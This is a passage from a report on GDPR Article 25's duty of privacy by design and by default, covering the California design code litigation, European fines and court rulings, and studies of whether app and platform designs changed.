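The other phrase was "best interests of children", which appeared in exceptions to several bans. California pointed out that family courts routinely use a similar test. But a family judge applies it to one child, with evidence about that child's life, while a business would have to apply it in advance to every child who might use its service. The court concluded that NetChoice was likely to succeed in challenging both phrases and kept the block on four restrictions on data use and one on dark patterns.

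The court did not object to open wording in general. The Act also told businesses to estimate users' ages with a "reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks", or to give everyone the protections meant for children. The quoted wording is close to Article 25's. The lower court had rejected the claim that this duty was too vague, but had blocked it on free-speech grounds. The Ninth Circuit lifted that block because NetChoice had not shown how the duty would affect speech across the many services it covers. Unlike Article 25, the Act gives businesses a safe option if they are unsure how accurate their estimates must be, because they can protect everyone.

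These were preliminary rulings on what NetChoice was likely to prove, and the case went back to the lower court. NetChoice calls the result a major victory, since five of the six provisions it challenged remain blocked. But EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, stressed in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that other parts of the Act could now take effect. It also argued that California could remove the vague phrases and keep the substance, and pointed out that newer design codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use those phrases.

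### What California did next

The ruling took effect on 3 April 2026, according to *April 3 Update*, a law firm's guide to the case (Pozza, Stewart and colleagues, 2026). Businesses then had to comply with the duties the court had not blocked, including age estimation and strict default settings. The rule on default settings still contained an exception for the "best interests of children", a phrase the court had found too vague elsewhere in the Act.

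California's legislature then followed much the same course as EPIC had suggested. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), describes the bill as a version of the Act without the provisions that courts had blocked, with further changes to avoid constitutional problems. The bill became law on 10 September 2026, repealing the 2022 Act and replacing it with similar duties (CalMatters, 2026). Because it was not an urgency bill, it should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's usual timetable.

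| Subject | 2022 Act | After the 2026 ruling | Replacement law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses of data | No use that is "materially detrimental" to a child | Blocked | Reasonable steps against four listed kinds of harm |
| Collecting data | Only what the service needs, unless more is in children's "best interests" | Blocked | Only what the service needs, with specific exceptions |
| Profiling | Off by default, unless there are appropriate safeguards and it is necessary or in children's "best interests" | Blocked | Off by default, unless there are appropriate safeguards and it is necessary for the service or for a child's safety, privacy or education |
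| Default settings | High privacy, unless another setting is in children's "best interests" | In force | High privacy, with no such exception |
| Age | Estimate with reasonable certainty, or protect everyone | In force | Similar, but linked to age signals from app stores and operating systems |

The restriction on collecting data, like Article 25's default duty, limited a company to the data it needed. The court blocked the restriction because of its exception. The replacement law keeps the limit, along with the requirement of "appropriate safeguards" for profiling, so California's legislators evidently thought that words like "necessary" and "appropriate" could survive a legal challenge.

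The replacement's wording on harm to children has moved towards tests that courts know. The April version referred to significant mental suffering in an "average child". The final version requires reasonable steps to prevent "severe and reasonably foreseeable" psychological or emotional harm to a "reasonable child", so a business is not liable because of one unusually sensitive user. But companies could still disagree about when distress becomes severe, and the maximum penalties have doubled. The original Act gave companies 90 days to correct a violation after a warning, until the courts blocked that provision along with a duty to write risk assessments. The new law has no such period, although the state's Attorney General can issue regulations to clarify the law's requirements.

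American constitutional law does not apply to Article 25. The EU has its own principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to know their obligations, but European courts accept general wording if case law and professional advice can make it predictable. Article 25 would probably also do better under the American test than the California Act did. The GDPR requires a company to consider possible harms when it chooses a safeguard, whereas the blocked California ban made an undefined harm the violation. A bookshop can work out whether it needs a date of birth to sell a book, even if it can't predict every way a customer might be upset.

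## What have regulators punished and ordered under this duty?

Most designs that regulators have punished under Article 25 were about as easy to judge as the bookshop's requirement that customers give their date of birth. Instagram displayed children's phone numbers and email addresses, and a Berlin landlord kept tenants' financial records in an archive with no provision for deleting them. Regulators have been less willing to tell companies what to build instead. Some of their largest cases took more than six years.

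### What the fines add up to

For their 2023 study, Michelakaki and Barros Vale picked 92 cases (82 decisions by regulators and ten court rulings). They chose the cases they thought most important, so the sample is better evidence of what regulators object to than of how often they object. Their country table covers the United Kingdom and 15 members of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

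| Country | Decisions | Total fines (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | 670,000,000 |
| Italy | 17 | 67,631,046 |
| Germany | 1 | 14,500,000 |
| Greece | 5 | 9,675,000 |
| Spain | 3 | 4,320,000 |
| Poland | 12 | 2,459,841 |
| France | 1 | 800,000 |
| Hungary | 4 | 782,721 |
| Finland | 12 | 733,000 |
| Norway | 2 | 352,327 |
| Belgium | 6 | 326,500 |
| Romania | 4 | 158,500 |
| Iceland | 5 | 28,646 |
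| Austria | 2 | 0 |
| Denmark | 2 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 |

The rows add up to 81 decisions, one fewer than the study's figure, and about €772 million in fines. Ireland accounts for 87% of that amount because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead regulator. Elsewhere most fines were small. Finland's total was €733,000, of which €608,000 came from one case against a psychotherapy company whose patient records a hacker stole.

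The table overstates the fines for breaching Article 25 because it counts each fine in full, including any part imposed for other breaches. Ireland fined Instagram's owner, now called Meta, €405 million, but only €75 million was for Article 25. Ireland's €265 million fine over Facebook's search tools was entirely for Article 25, which therefore accounts for about half of the Irish total. Greece fined the telecoms company Cosmote €6 million, including €1.3 million for Article 25. Belgium's total still includes a €5,000 fine that a Brussels court annulled in 2021. At least two of the decisions, one Danish and one British, did not mention Article 25.

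The study covers decisions only up to March 2023. In September 2023 Ireland fined TikTok €345 million, partly under Article 25, and in December 2024 it fined Meta €251 million, of which €240 million was for Article 25. Adding just these two fines brings the total to about €1.37 billion, counting each fine in full. The Article 25 portions of Meta's three fines add up to €580 million.

### Open unless the user closes it

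The biggest cases concern settings that exposed people by default. Instagram set no age limit for business accounts, so children could switch to one, and until 2019 these accounts had to display contact details. Children's new accounts were also public unless they changed the setting. Meta pointed to its measures against grooming, such as limits on direct messages to minors, but the Irish regulator replied that these dealt with problems only after they had arisen. It also rejected the idea that an account has to be public to be useful, since people can find and follow others without publishing anything publicly.

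For part of 2020, TikTok similarly made child users' accounts public by default. During that time, it also let an adult link to a child's account through a feature meant for parents, without checking that the adult was a parent or guardian.

Facebook's fault was harder to see from the outside. Its search tools let people find friends by entering a phone number or email address. Scrapers, who collect data in bulk with automated tools, could enter huge quantities of random numbers and see whose profile matched each one. A dataset covering 533 million users appeared online. Users' numbers were searchable by default, including numbers they had given Facebook only to secure their login.

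Meta argued that it had followed industry best practice by limiting the rate of searches and employing a team to fight scraping. The regulator found this insufficient for a service of that size. Unusually, it also described better safeguards. The tool could have returned several near matches instead of one exact match, and it could have detected bots. The regulator fined Meta €150 million under the design paragraph and €115 million under the default paragraph.

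France's regulator applied the default paragraph even to a button in Discord, a chat service. When users in a voice room clicked the "X" on the main window, the window closed but they stayed connected, and the others could still hear them. Discord said that similar applications worked the same way and that users could change the setting. The regulator fined it €800,000 because people expect an "X" to close a program and Discord had not warned them clearly enough.

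In all four cases, the company could have fixed the fault by changing the software, but not by training staff.

### Systems that keep too much or show too much

Berlin's regulator fined the landlord Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million in 2019. The company had archived tenants' personal and financial information that it no longer had a valid reason to keep, and had made no provision for removing the information. The regulator called such archives "data graveyards" and said it often found them. Norway's roads authority kept toll-point licence plate records for more than ten years, and the country's regulator blamed the lack of built-in protections such as automatic deletion.

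Deutsche Wohnen contested the fine, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In December 2023 the Court ruled that an authority can fine a company directly without identifying a responsible manager, but only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company is negligent if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, even if it did not know which rule it was breaking. This gives companies some protection against the vagueness of Article 25, because a company that could not have foreseen the regulator's reading should not have to pay a fine, although it can still receive an order.

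Other cases concern staff who could see more personal data than they needed. At the food delivery company Deliveroo, operators could move between the order and communications systems and see details of every rider, including riders unconnected to the complaint they were handling. Italy's regulator fined the company €2.5 million. It also fined a health authority in north-eastern Italy €70,000 because, as in the earlier hospital example, staff had unrestricted access to the records of patients they were not treating.

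Two decisions concerned AI systems that analysed people's faces or voices. The Spanish supermarket chain Mercadona installed facial recognition to keep out people convicted of crimes against it. Spain's regulator fined it €2.52 million, noting that a mask would defeat the system and that the shops could have given photographs to their security guards. The regulator thought this organisational measure would have been better than a technical one. In Hungary, Budapest Bank used software that claimed to detect emotion in the voices of customers who phoned its helpline, so that staff could call the most upset ones back first. The bank had not told customers about the analysis, and Hungary's regulator fined it about €700,000 and ordered it to comply.

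The Meta decision of December 2024 is the clearest case of a dangerous interaction between features. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) explains that Facebook's "View As" feature let users see their own page as another person would see it. In July 2017 Facebook added a video uploader. If someone opened the uploader from within "View As", together with a birthday greeting tool, it created a token, a coded key that proves to Facebook's systems who a user is. The token belonged to the other person and gave full access to that person's profile. An attacker could then do the same from that account to reach others. In two weeks of September 2018, attackers gained the ability to log on to about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe.

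The company could have limited the damage by issuing a token that could only upload a video. The regulator fined it €130 million for failing to protect the GDPR's principles in the system's design, and €110 million for failing to ensure that the system used only necessary data by default. The remaining €11 million was for incomplete notification and records of the breach.

### Missing procedures count too

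Many Article 25 decisions do not concern software design. Michelakaki and Barros Vale found that the cases on the choice of measures mainly showed the importance of organisational measures. For example, Hungary's regulator fined a company because it had no internal rules for handling an absent employee's email account. Poland's regulator found that an energy supplier had breached the design duty by failing to audit the contractor that ran its customer database. Outsiders had copied the data of 137,314 people from that database.

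A company can breach the duty by lacking a procedure, but having one may not be enough when a well-known technical fix is available. A probation officer at a Polish court lost an unencrypted USB stick with data on 400 people. The court had trained its staff and told them which protections to use, but the regulator said that it could not leave its duties as controller to employees and should have encrypted such devices or done without them. Italy's regulator fined Bologna's airport €40,000 after it argued that encrypting reports from whistleblowers would cost too much and that only a few technicians could read them.

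A company therefore runs a real risk if it relies on training where encryption or an access limit is standard. The cases give much less guidance when the technical fix is new, expensive or disputed.

### What the Court of Justice has added

The Court did not take its first good opportunity to interpret the default paragraph. A Luxembourg court had asked it whether a public register of company owners was compatible with Article 25. In its 2022 judgment, the Court objected to general public access on privacy and data protection grounds, without discussing Article 25 in detail.

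In December 2023 the Court ruled that a data breach does not by itself prove that a controller's safeguards were not "appropriate". Hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency and published data on millions of people. The Court held that national courts have to examine the actual measures and risks, and that the controller has to prove its measures were good enough. A month later it took the same view in a case where an employee had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person. These rulings concern the GDPR's articles on the controller's general responsibility and on security, but Article 25 also requires "appropriate" measures, so the reasoning probably carries over. If it does, regulators applying Article 25 will need a finding about the safeguards as well as the leak. Iceland's regulator, for instance, had fined a school about €8,600 under Article 25 after a teacher attached the wrong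 file to an email. Such a decision would now need a finding about the school's safeguards, and the regulator did say that the school lacked robust ones.

The Court's most demanding ruling on design came two years later, in December 2025. According to the CJEU's press release, *Data protection* (2025), an unidentified person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. It appeared on publi24.ro, a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

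Russmedia argued that it merely hosted what others wrote. The Court held that it was a controller, partly because of its terms of use. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, explains that these terms let the company use, modify and pass on the content, so it was not publishing only on the advertiser's behalf. As a controller, a marketplace has to do the following:

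1. Before publication, identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as claims about a person's sex life.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person described and, if not, whether that person has given explicit consent.
3. Refuse the advertisement if there is no consent and no other exception applies.
4. Take security measures to prevent other sites from copying sensitive advertisements that it does publish.

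The CJEU's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) lists Article 25 among the provisions interpreted, along with those on responsibility and security. Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) links the marketplace's duties to the Court's remarks on privacy by design. Article 25 also sets the timing. According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, the marketplace must have the measures in place as soon as it designs the service.

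The judgment matters for technology-neutral law because the Court derived specific functions from a text that sets only an outcome. The GDPR does not mention advertisements or identity checks, but a marketplace must now be able to stop a sensitive advertisement before anyone sees it. The Court left the technique open. A small site could have an employee read every submission, while a large one would probably need software. Either way, the site has to hold the advertisement until the check is complete, and this hold is an architectural safeguard even if a person does the checking.

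The fourth duty is less definite. Woods notes that the Court did not make marketplaces strictly liable for copying, and that nobody yet knows which technical measures would be enough. It is also unclear how thoroughly a site must verify identity, and anonymous advertising may become difficult. EU law forbids requiring platforms to monitor all their content. The Court said these checks do not amount to such monitoring but did not explain why, even though a site would seem to have to examine every advertisement to find the sensitive ones. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) treats the ruling as controversial because Russmedia could be liable even though it had removed the advertisement promptly, as the older rules for hosts required.

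The ruling may not extend far beyond sensitive data, for which the GDPR usually requires explicit consent. But within that area it has more force than a regulator's decision, because it binds every national court in the EU that faces a similar question.

### Orders that name a change and orders that do not

Regulators can fine a company for a past design and can also order changes to the next one. The GDPR lets an authority order a company to comply "in a specified manner" where appropriate, so regulators can require a specific safeguard, though they use this power unevenly.

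| Case | What the authority ordered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, Rome's parking meters (2021) | Log and monitor activity in the system; set storage limits and keep to them | The logging method and the length of storage |
| Romania, cameras in a block of flats (2020) | Switch off remote access; limit access to a specified number of people | Very little |
| Iceland, a child protection committee (2022) | Forbid staff to use their own phones, computers and email accounts for casework | How to enforce the ban |
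| Italy, TikTok (2021) | Introduce suitable age barriers; limit processing for users whose age it could not verify | How to check age |
| Belgium, cookies on news websites (2022) | Comply within three months | The whole remedy |

The Rome case began with a report about parking meters that required drivers to type in their licence plates. The company Atac ran the system for the city, which had not told its contractors how long to keep the data. Most of the fault was therefore in the paperwork, but the regulator fined the city €800,000 and made it add logging. The AI Act also requires logging in high-risk systems, but here the regulator imposed it in a single case under an open-ended duty.

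The Romanian order is even more precise, although the fine was only €500. A camera system in a block of flats has few parts, and an official can easily see that switching off remote access would help. Precision is harder with a large platform, where a badly chosen remedy could break other features or create new risks. Even so, the Irish orders of 2022 against Instagram and Facebook both required Meta to take a range of specified remedial actions.

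Italy's regulator took another approach with TikTok. It found that asking users their age and watching their behaviour did not keep out children under 13. It did not specify a check that would work, but it restricted TikTok's use of data about anyone whose age the company could not verify, which gave TikTok a commercial reason to find one quickly. An order of this type can push a company to build a safeguard without naming a technology, but the company and its competitors still have to guess what the regulator will accept.

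The difficulty of judging age checks came up again in the Irish case against TikTok, which concerned children's accounts. The EDPB, which settles disputes between national regulators, had serious doubts about the checks TikTok used in 2020, but it declined to find a breach of Article 25 because it did not have enough information about the state of the art at the time. Because the standard moves with technology, the regulator has to work out what was available when the company made its choice. This was simple for MD5, the outdated algorithm in the Finnish school case, but not for age checks.

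Regulators could also help by explaining why a design passed. Denmark's did so in 2021, when it examined how the IT University of Copenhagen supervised online exams. The software recorded video, sound and screens only during the exam. The university encrypted the recordings, kept them for 21 days and limited who could watch them. It had also searched the market for the least intrusive product. The regulator approved the design and recommended adding a second login step. That same year, Italy's regulator fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 for its exam software, which captured details such as the applications open on a student's computer. Bocconi could keep the data for five years, or longer if there was a legal dispute. A university can learn a good deal about what to record and how long to keep it by comparing these two decisions on the same kind of product, and few other topics have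 such a pair of decisions.

### Acting before anyone is harmed

Authorities disagree most about enforcing Article 25 before anything has gone wrong, even though the duty begins when the controller decides how to process personal data.

Belgium's regulator is willing to act early. It held that Article 25 could apply when the finance ministry put free tax guidance behind a compulsory Microsoft login, even though the complainants had refused to log in and the system had never processed their data through it. It also fined a medical laboratory €20,000 for letting doctors view test results over an unencrypted connection, although the laboratory said it had detected no attack. Ireland's regulator found that Airbnb had breached data minimisation by asking a man for a copy of his photo ID, even though he declined and proved his identity another way.

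Spain's regulator reached a similar position only after other regulators objected. The recruitment agency Michael Page had asked a Dutch woman for identity documents before it would show her the data it held on her, which the Spanish regulator at first considered a legitimate precaution. The Portuguese and Berlin regulators objected that nobody had questioned who she was, and that collecting the documents created a new risk of theft. The Spanish regulator reconsidered and fined the agency €300,000.

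Austria's regulator refused to act for a man who said a public repository lacked the safeguards to protect his data, because he could not show that anyone had gained improper access. Austria's Supreme Court similarly held that a clause in a car rental contract could not by itself breach the default duty, which requires companies to take measures and does not regulate the wording of contracts.

Michelakaki and Barros Vale place Finland in the cautious group. Its regulator found that a housing company's request for customers' health data would be unlawful, but issued only a warning because the company had not yet collected any. This seems reasonable, since the GDPR provides for warnings when intended processing is likely to break the law, and the company learned of the problem while it was still easy to correct. Austria's approach is harder to defend, since a person whose data are exposed may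 never find out who has seen the data.

A simpler reason regulators rarely act early is that they can hardly object to a design before launch if nobody has told them about it. Many of the security cases in the study began with a company's own breach report, a news story or a complaint, not with an inspection.

Individual authorities are also not always consistent. Belgium's regulator punished several politicians for using citizens' data in election campaigns but found an Article 25 breach in only one of five cases, and the court annulled the €5,000 fine in that case. Courts have differed over compensation too. After the Facebook scraping, a court in Heilbronn held in January 2023 that Article 25 gave users no claim to damages. In the same month, a court in Stuttgart awarded a user €300 over the same default setting. Germany's Federal Court of Justice moved towards the Stuttgart view in November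 2024, when it ruled that losing control of one's data can be damage in itself.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on when to fine, published in September 2026 and open for public comment until 13 November, should reduce some of these differences. Authorities would first check that the law allows a fine for the breach and for the party concerned, and that the breach was intentional or negligent. They would then weigh aggravating and mitigating factors, and ask whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. A reprimand would usually be enough for a minor breach, but there would be "a strong presumption" in favour of a fine for anything more serious. This would make it harder to start with an order in doubtful design cases, unless the authority treats the doubt as a reason to find no negligence.

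### Why design faults often go by another name

The GDPR caps fines for breaching Article 25 at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap for breaching the basic principles in Article 5, such as data minimisation or fairness, is €20 million or 4%. A company with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks up to €20 million for a bad design and up to €40 million for any unlawful data use that results.

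The maximum fine affects even fines far below it, because the EDPB's method for calculating fines sets the starting amount as a share of the maximum. For a highly serious breach, that share is at least 20%. The fine for the company in the example would therefore start at €4 million or more under Article 25 and €8 million or more under Article 5.

If an authority charges breaches of both Article 5 and Article 25 for the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the graver breach. Adding Article 25 to an Article 5 charge therefore does not raise the maximum, but it requires the authority to argue about the state of the art, cost and risk. An authority that wants its decision to withstand a legal challenge has good reason to leave Article 25 out.

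The lower ceiling does not explain everything. Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, so the Article 25 maximum for the December 2024 decision was roughly €2.5 billion, about ten times the actual fine. In the scraping case, Ireland imposed one of the largest fines in this field under Article 25 alone.

Regulators also handle some design faults as security cases. In September 2024 Ireland fined Meta €91 million under the GDPR's rules on security and breach notification for storing some users' passwords in readable form. In the Danish municipality of Kolding, a supplier changed the tool that managed access rights, and documents from about 400,000 cases became open to all 2,400 employees. The municipality did not notice for several years. Denmark's regulator treated this as a security breach and did not mention Article 25. A search limited to Article 25 decisions therefore misses a good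 deal of what regulators have done about bad design, including precedents useful to developers.

Ignoring a regulator's order falls under the higher ceiling for fines, so a company that leaves a design unchanged after an order faces twice the maximum fine it faced for the original design. This makes the wording of orders more important, because a company can argue for a long time about whether it has complied "appropriately", but there is little room to argue about whether Rome logs activity in its parking system.

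In its latest large decision, on 21 September 2026, the Irish regulator fined Google €403 million over location data, more than six years after opening its inquiry (Irish Data Protection Commission, *Data Protection Commission fines Google €403 million*, 2026). The inquiry began in February 2020, after complaints from consumer organisations, and examined how three features had worked between May 2018 and that month. Two of them, Web & App Activity and Location History, kept location data for longer than necessary. A default storage limit could prevent this fault, as it could the similar one in Deutsche Wohnen's archive. But the announced findings concern lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and retention, and do not include a breach of Article 25.

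The inquiry took six years and seven months. The "View As" decision came more than six years after the breach, but the scraping inquiry took only 19 months and the Instagram inquiry two years. A late fine may still deter other companies, but a late order is less useful because the system it addresses may no longer exist. Facebook had removed the faulty "View As" function in 2018, and the regulator's 2024 announcement mentions reprimands and fines but no order to change anything.

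The regulator ordered Google to bring its processing into compliance within six months. The announcement does not name a storage period, a default setting or any other change. The regulator has not yet published the full decision, which may be more specific.

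## Has the duty changed how systems are built?

The order against Google gives the company until about March 2027 to change how it handles location data. Such an order binds only the company it names, while Article 25 binds every controller, including the great majority that regulators will never investigate. A researcher could credit Article 25 with a safeguard in one of those controllers' systems only by showing that the product itself changed, that the law caused the change and that the change lasted.

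Instagram shows how hard it is to tell whether the duty caused a design change. In July 2021 it began making new accounts private by default for people under 16, or under 18 in some countries. This reversed the kind of default for which Ireland later fined Meta. But Ireland's regulator had been investigating Instagram since 2020, and the UK's Children's Code, a set of design standards under British data protection law, was due to take effect that September. Either pressure could explain the change, as could the company's wish for better publicity.

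### What auditors found in schools

The UK still has its own version of the GDPR, including Article 25. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has audited both the schools that buy software and the companies that sell it.

The ICO's *Education sector* (2020) page covers voluntary audits of 11 multi-academy trusts, which each run a group of state schools and together were responsible for 325. Anulka Clarke, then the ICO's acting director of regulatory assurance, said the report might be "tough reading for some", although the auditors also highlighted good practice. Her remark suggests weaknesses in how the trusts handled data, but it is not evidence of how their software was designed.

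The ICO's *Edtech examined* (2026) covers its 2024 and 2025 audits of 28 companies that sell educational software. The sample is small, but these companies supply much of the market. Turner reports in *ICO Finds Widespread Failings in How Edtech Firms Handle Children's Data* that those selling safeguarding and data integration systems reached more than 90% of UK schools, by their own estimates.

*ICO spotlight on Edtech* (Leiu, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of the companies could not show how they had built children's privacy into decisions about their products. Almost half had not properly considered data minimisation. Some companies' products required schools to hand over details such as a pupil's ethnicity, health conditions or eligibility for free school meals, whether or not the product needed them. This was the same mistake as the bookshop's compulsory date of birth, but with more sensitive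 data.

Vague wording was only part of the problem, because a clearer definition of "appropriate measures" would not have helped companies that didn't know the duty applied to them. Most of the companies thought they were processors acting on a school's instructions, which would put them outside Article 25. The ICO found that almost 70% were controllers for at least some of what they did, because they also used pupils' data for their own purposes, such as developing new features or training AI. Over 40% had never carried out a data protection impact assessment, often because they wrongly believed they were only processors.

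The audits are limited evidence. The companies volunteered, the ICO recorded how things stood on the day, and it received no evidence of actual harm to children. The two sets of audits covered different kinds of organisation, so they cannot show a trend. The companies accepted 98% of the ICO's 596 recommendations, which suggests that an audit can prompt changes that the article alone had not. But they may not have carried out every recommendation they accepted, and the ICO is still asking the 12 companies with the highest risks for proof.

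Regulators' decisions may also encourage companies to concentrate on documents. Dewitte's *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments* reviews 177 decisions from 24 countries up to the end of 2023. In the largest group, regulators faulted the controller for a missing or inadequate risk assessment, and in many others they criticised poor documentation. Some of these cases concerned software, including the one about children's contact details on Instagram. But a company that reads such a decision could easily conclude that it needs a better assessment and leave its product unchanged.

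### Tracking in apps before and after the GDPR

Software is better evidence than paperwork, and researchers can examine apps without the company's permission. Many apps contain trackers, code that sends information about the user to other companies, usually for advertising or for statistics on how people use the app. Under Article 25, a torch app should not by default send an advertising company information about who is using it, because the app can work without doing so.

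Kollnig, Binns and colleagues (2021), in *Before and after GDPR*, compared apps from Google's UK app store in 2017 and early 2020. They searched each app's code for web addresses belonging to tracking companies.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Apps examined | 958,270 | 1,000,750 |
| Apps with at least one tracker address | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Tracker addresses in the median app | 9 | 11 |
| Tracking companies in the median app | 5 | 5 |
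| Apps with more than ten tracking companies | 15.3% | 15.8% |

Old software does not explain the result, because developers had updated about three quarters of the 2020 apps since the GDPR began to apply. The median number of tracking companies in children's apps fell from six to five, which was still as many as in apps overall.

An address in the code does not prove that the app ever contacts it. An earlier study by some of the same researchers dealt with this by running a representative sample of the 2020 apps. About 70% sent data to tracking companies when first opened, and fewer than 10% asked for the consent that the law required. EU law had required consent for most such tracking since 2009, so the GDPR added higher fines and stricter conditions to a rule that developers were already ignoring.

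Kollnig and colleagues say their data cannot show what the GDPR caused, because they had no group of similar apps outside the law's reach. Tracking might have grown faster without the law. But the comparison rules out the large, visible fall in tracking that many people had expected.

Later work on apps is not much more encouraging. *The TCF doesn't really A(A)ID* (2026) cites a study in which 28% of 86,000 Android apps sent personal data to advertising companies before getting consent, a potential breach of the GDPR. The drop from the earlier study's 70% is not a sign of progress, because the two studies counted different things.

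Websites may have responded better than apps. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) concludes that the law probably contributed to a fall in the number of trackers on websites, though its researchers could not establish how. One possible reason for the difference is that website owners have more control. App developers usually add tracking by installing a tracking company's ready-made package, without access to its source code or any say in how it works. Article 25 still makes them responsible for the result.

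### Children's accounts on the largest platforms

The best evidence of change comes from children's services. *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024) lists the child privacy and safety changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap announced between 2017 and early 2024. Wood wrote it for a research centre run by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the campaign group 5Rights Foundation. He had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO, which wrote the Children's Code, so he was partly assessing his former employer's work.

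He found 128 changes. Of these, 63 altered what happened by default and 37 gave users or parents a new tool, such as parental controls. The remaining 28 offered information or support. The most changes, 42, came in 2021, when the Children's Code took effect. Google, for example, switched off location history for everyone under 18, with no way to turn it back on.

The four companies made only 12 changes to defaults from 2017 to 2020, although the default duty in Article 25 of the GDPR applied for more than half of that period. They made 25 in 2021, most of them in the summer or early autumn. The Children's Code says children's settings must be "high privacy" by default unless the company has a compelling reason not to do this. The companies seem to have responded much more to this specific instruction than to the general duty behind it.

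Timing is still the main evidence for that link. Only five of the announcements mentioned any law. Four named the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and one named the EU's rules on audiovisual media. None mentioned the Children's Code or the GDPR. Wood thinks companies avoid crediting regulation because that might encourage more of it. This is plausible, but companies that acted for some other reason wouldn't have credited regulation either.

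The count also depends on what companies chose to publicise. Wood wrote to 50 companies, and only eight replied. A minor adjustment and a complete redesign each count as one change, and a company that started with poor settings has more changes to announce.

A follow-up report in May 2026 covered 70 platforms, including games and AI chatbots, and recorded 108 changes since 2024. According to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four largest companies had moved away from changing defaults and now most often added tools such as parental controls. Parental controls only work once a parent finds them and switches them on. The 5Rights Foundation's summary page, *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026), criticises the move to tools for shifting responsibility to the child.

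This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because the reports count new changes, and a company that has already made children's accounts private cannot do so again. Posos Devrani (2026) suggests in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* that the four companies had largely finished changing their default settings and turned to measures that are easier to announce and harder to verify. On the other platforms, defaults were still the most common type of change.

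A change to a product does not necessarily protect anyone. The follow-up found that 46 of the 70 platforms used at least one method of checking or estimating age. Posos Devrani contrasts this with a 2026 survey by the charity Internet Matters, in which almost half of children said age checks were easy to bypass and about a third said they had bypassed them. The ICO is more positive about its own work, stating on its *Objective 1* (2026) page, part of its reporting on 2025/26, that its interventions "are working" and have benefited more than a million children. The LSE researchers saw enforcement increasing in 2026 but had no evidence yet that it was changing companies' wider strategy.

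### Apple, publicity and other laws

Apple's app store rules show how much a private company can change without new legislation. From June 2019, Apple restricted the data that other companies could collect through children's apps. *Are iPhones Really Better for Privacy?* (2021) later compared apps on Android and iPhones. It found Google's advertising service AdMob in 71.7% of children's apps on Android and 14.7% on iPhones. Unity Ads, another advertising service, was in 27.0% on Android and 6.4% on iPhones.

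The GDPR applies equally to both systems, so it cannot account for the gap between them. Google's position on Android might explain some of the difference for AdMob, but it is less likely to explain the difference for Unity Ads, which belongs to another company. Many children's apps on both systems still sent unique identifiers to trackers.

In April 2021 Apple went further and made every iPhone app ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. Early reports showed that most people refused. Kollnig and colleagues also point out that Apple's own advertising business, which did not have to follow the same rule, tripled its market share on iPhones. Any fall in tracking after that date could be due to Apple's rule, so it would be wrong to credit Article 25 without separating the two effects.

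The law may still have contributed indirectly. Kollnig and colleagues argue that new privacy laws, more enforcement and rising public expectations helped to prompt the platforms' measures. If so, the GDPR had more effect by putting pressure on the two companies that control the app stores than by imposing duties on a million apps.

The effect of publicity is even harder to separate from that of the law. News that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users broke in March 2018, two months before the GDPR began to apply. A company that tightened its privacy settings that summer might have been worried about regulators, customers or both.

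Companies that serve children also face several laws at once, including the Digital Services Act, the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 and an American law on children's privacy. Comparing countries would help show which law caused a change. If a company introduced a default only in the UK, the Children's Code would be the obvious cause. A worldwide change is harder to interpret, since the company may find it cheaper to run one version of its product. Wood recommends that companies state which countries each change covers, because their announcements often leave this out.

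### Who feels responsible for privacy

Interviews with people who build software help explain why a legal duty on a company may not affect its products. The older interviews mostly describe attitudes from before the GDPR or from its early years.

For *Privacy by designers* (2017), Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers. The developers tended to think of privacy as security, meaning keeping outsiders away from the data. They also tended to prefer policies to safeguards built into the architecture, the opposite of what supporters of privacy by design want. Hadar and colleagues found that the "privacy climate" at work, meaning the signals developers picked up about how much their employer cared about privacy, influenced them most, more than direct requirements or regulation.

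Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019), in *Engineering Privacy by Design*, asked six senior engineers whether they felt able and willing to protect privacy. Many did not see it as their responsibility, felt they had little control over it, and found dealing with lawyers frustrating. Six participants are too few to show how common these attitudes are, but all of them worked at leading companies and research institutions, where one would expect privacy to get more attention than at a small software firm.

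Ari Waldman, the critic who called Article 25 hopelessly vague, did fieldwork among technologists and lawyers in the United States to test a more optimistic account by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who had described senior privacy officers making privacy part of how their companies worked. Waldman (2018) found that this had not reached many of the people designing products, some of whom had a narrow idea of what privacy meant. His later article, *Privacy Law's False Promise*, drew on interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and the executives of firms that sell compliance software. He argued that companies were treating privacy law as a set of documents to complete, and that these documents were taking the place of actual protection.

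His argument only partly fits the school software audits. If companies were hiding weak products behind good paperwork, the paperwork should have been good, but the ICO found that almost 90% of the 28 companies had gaps in their records of how they used data.

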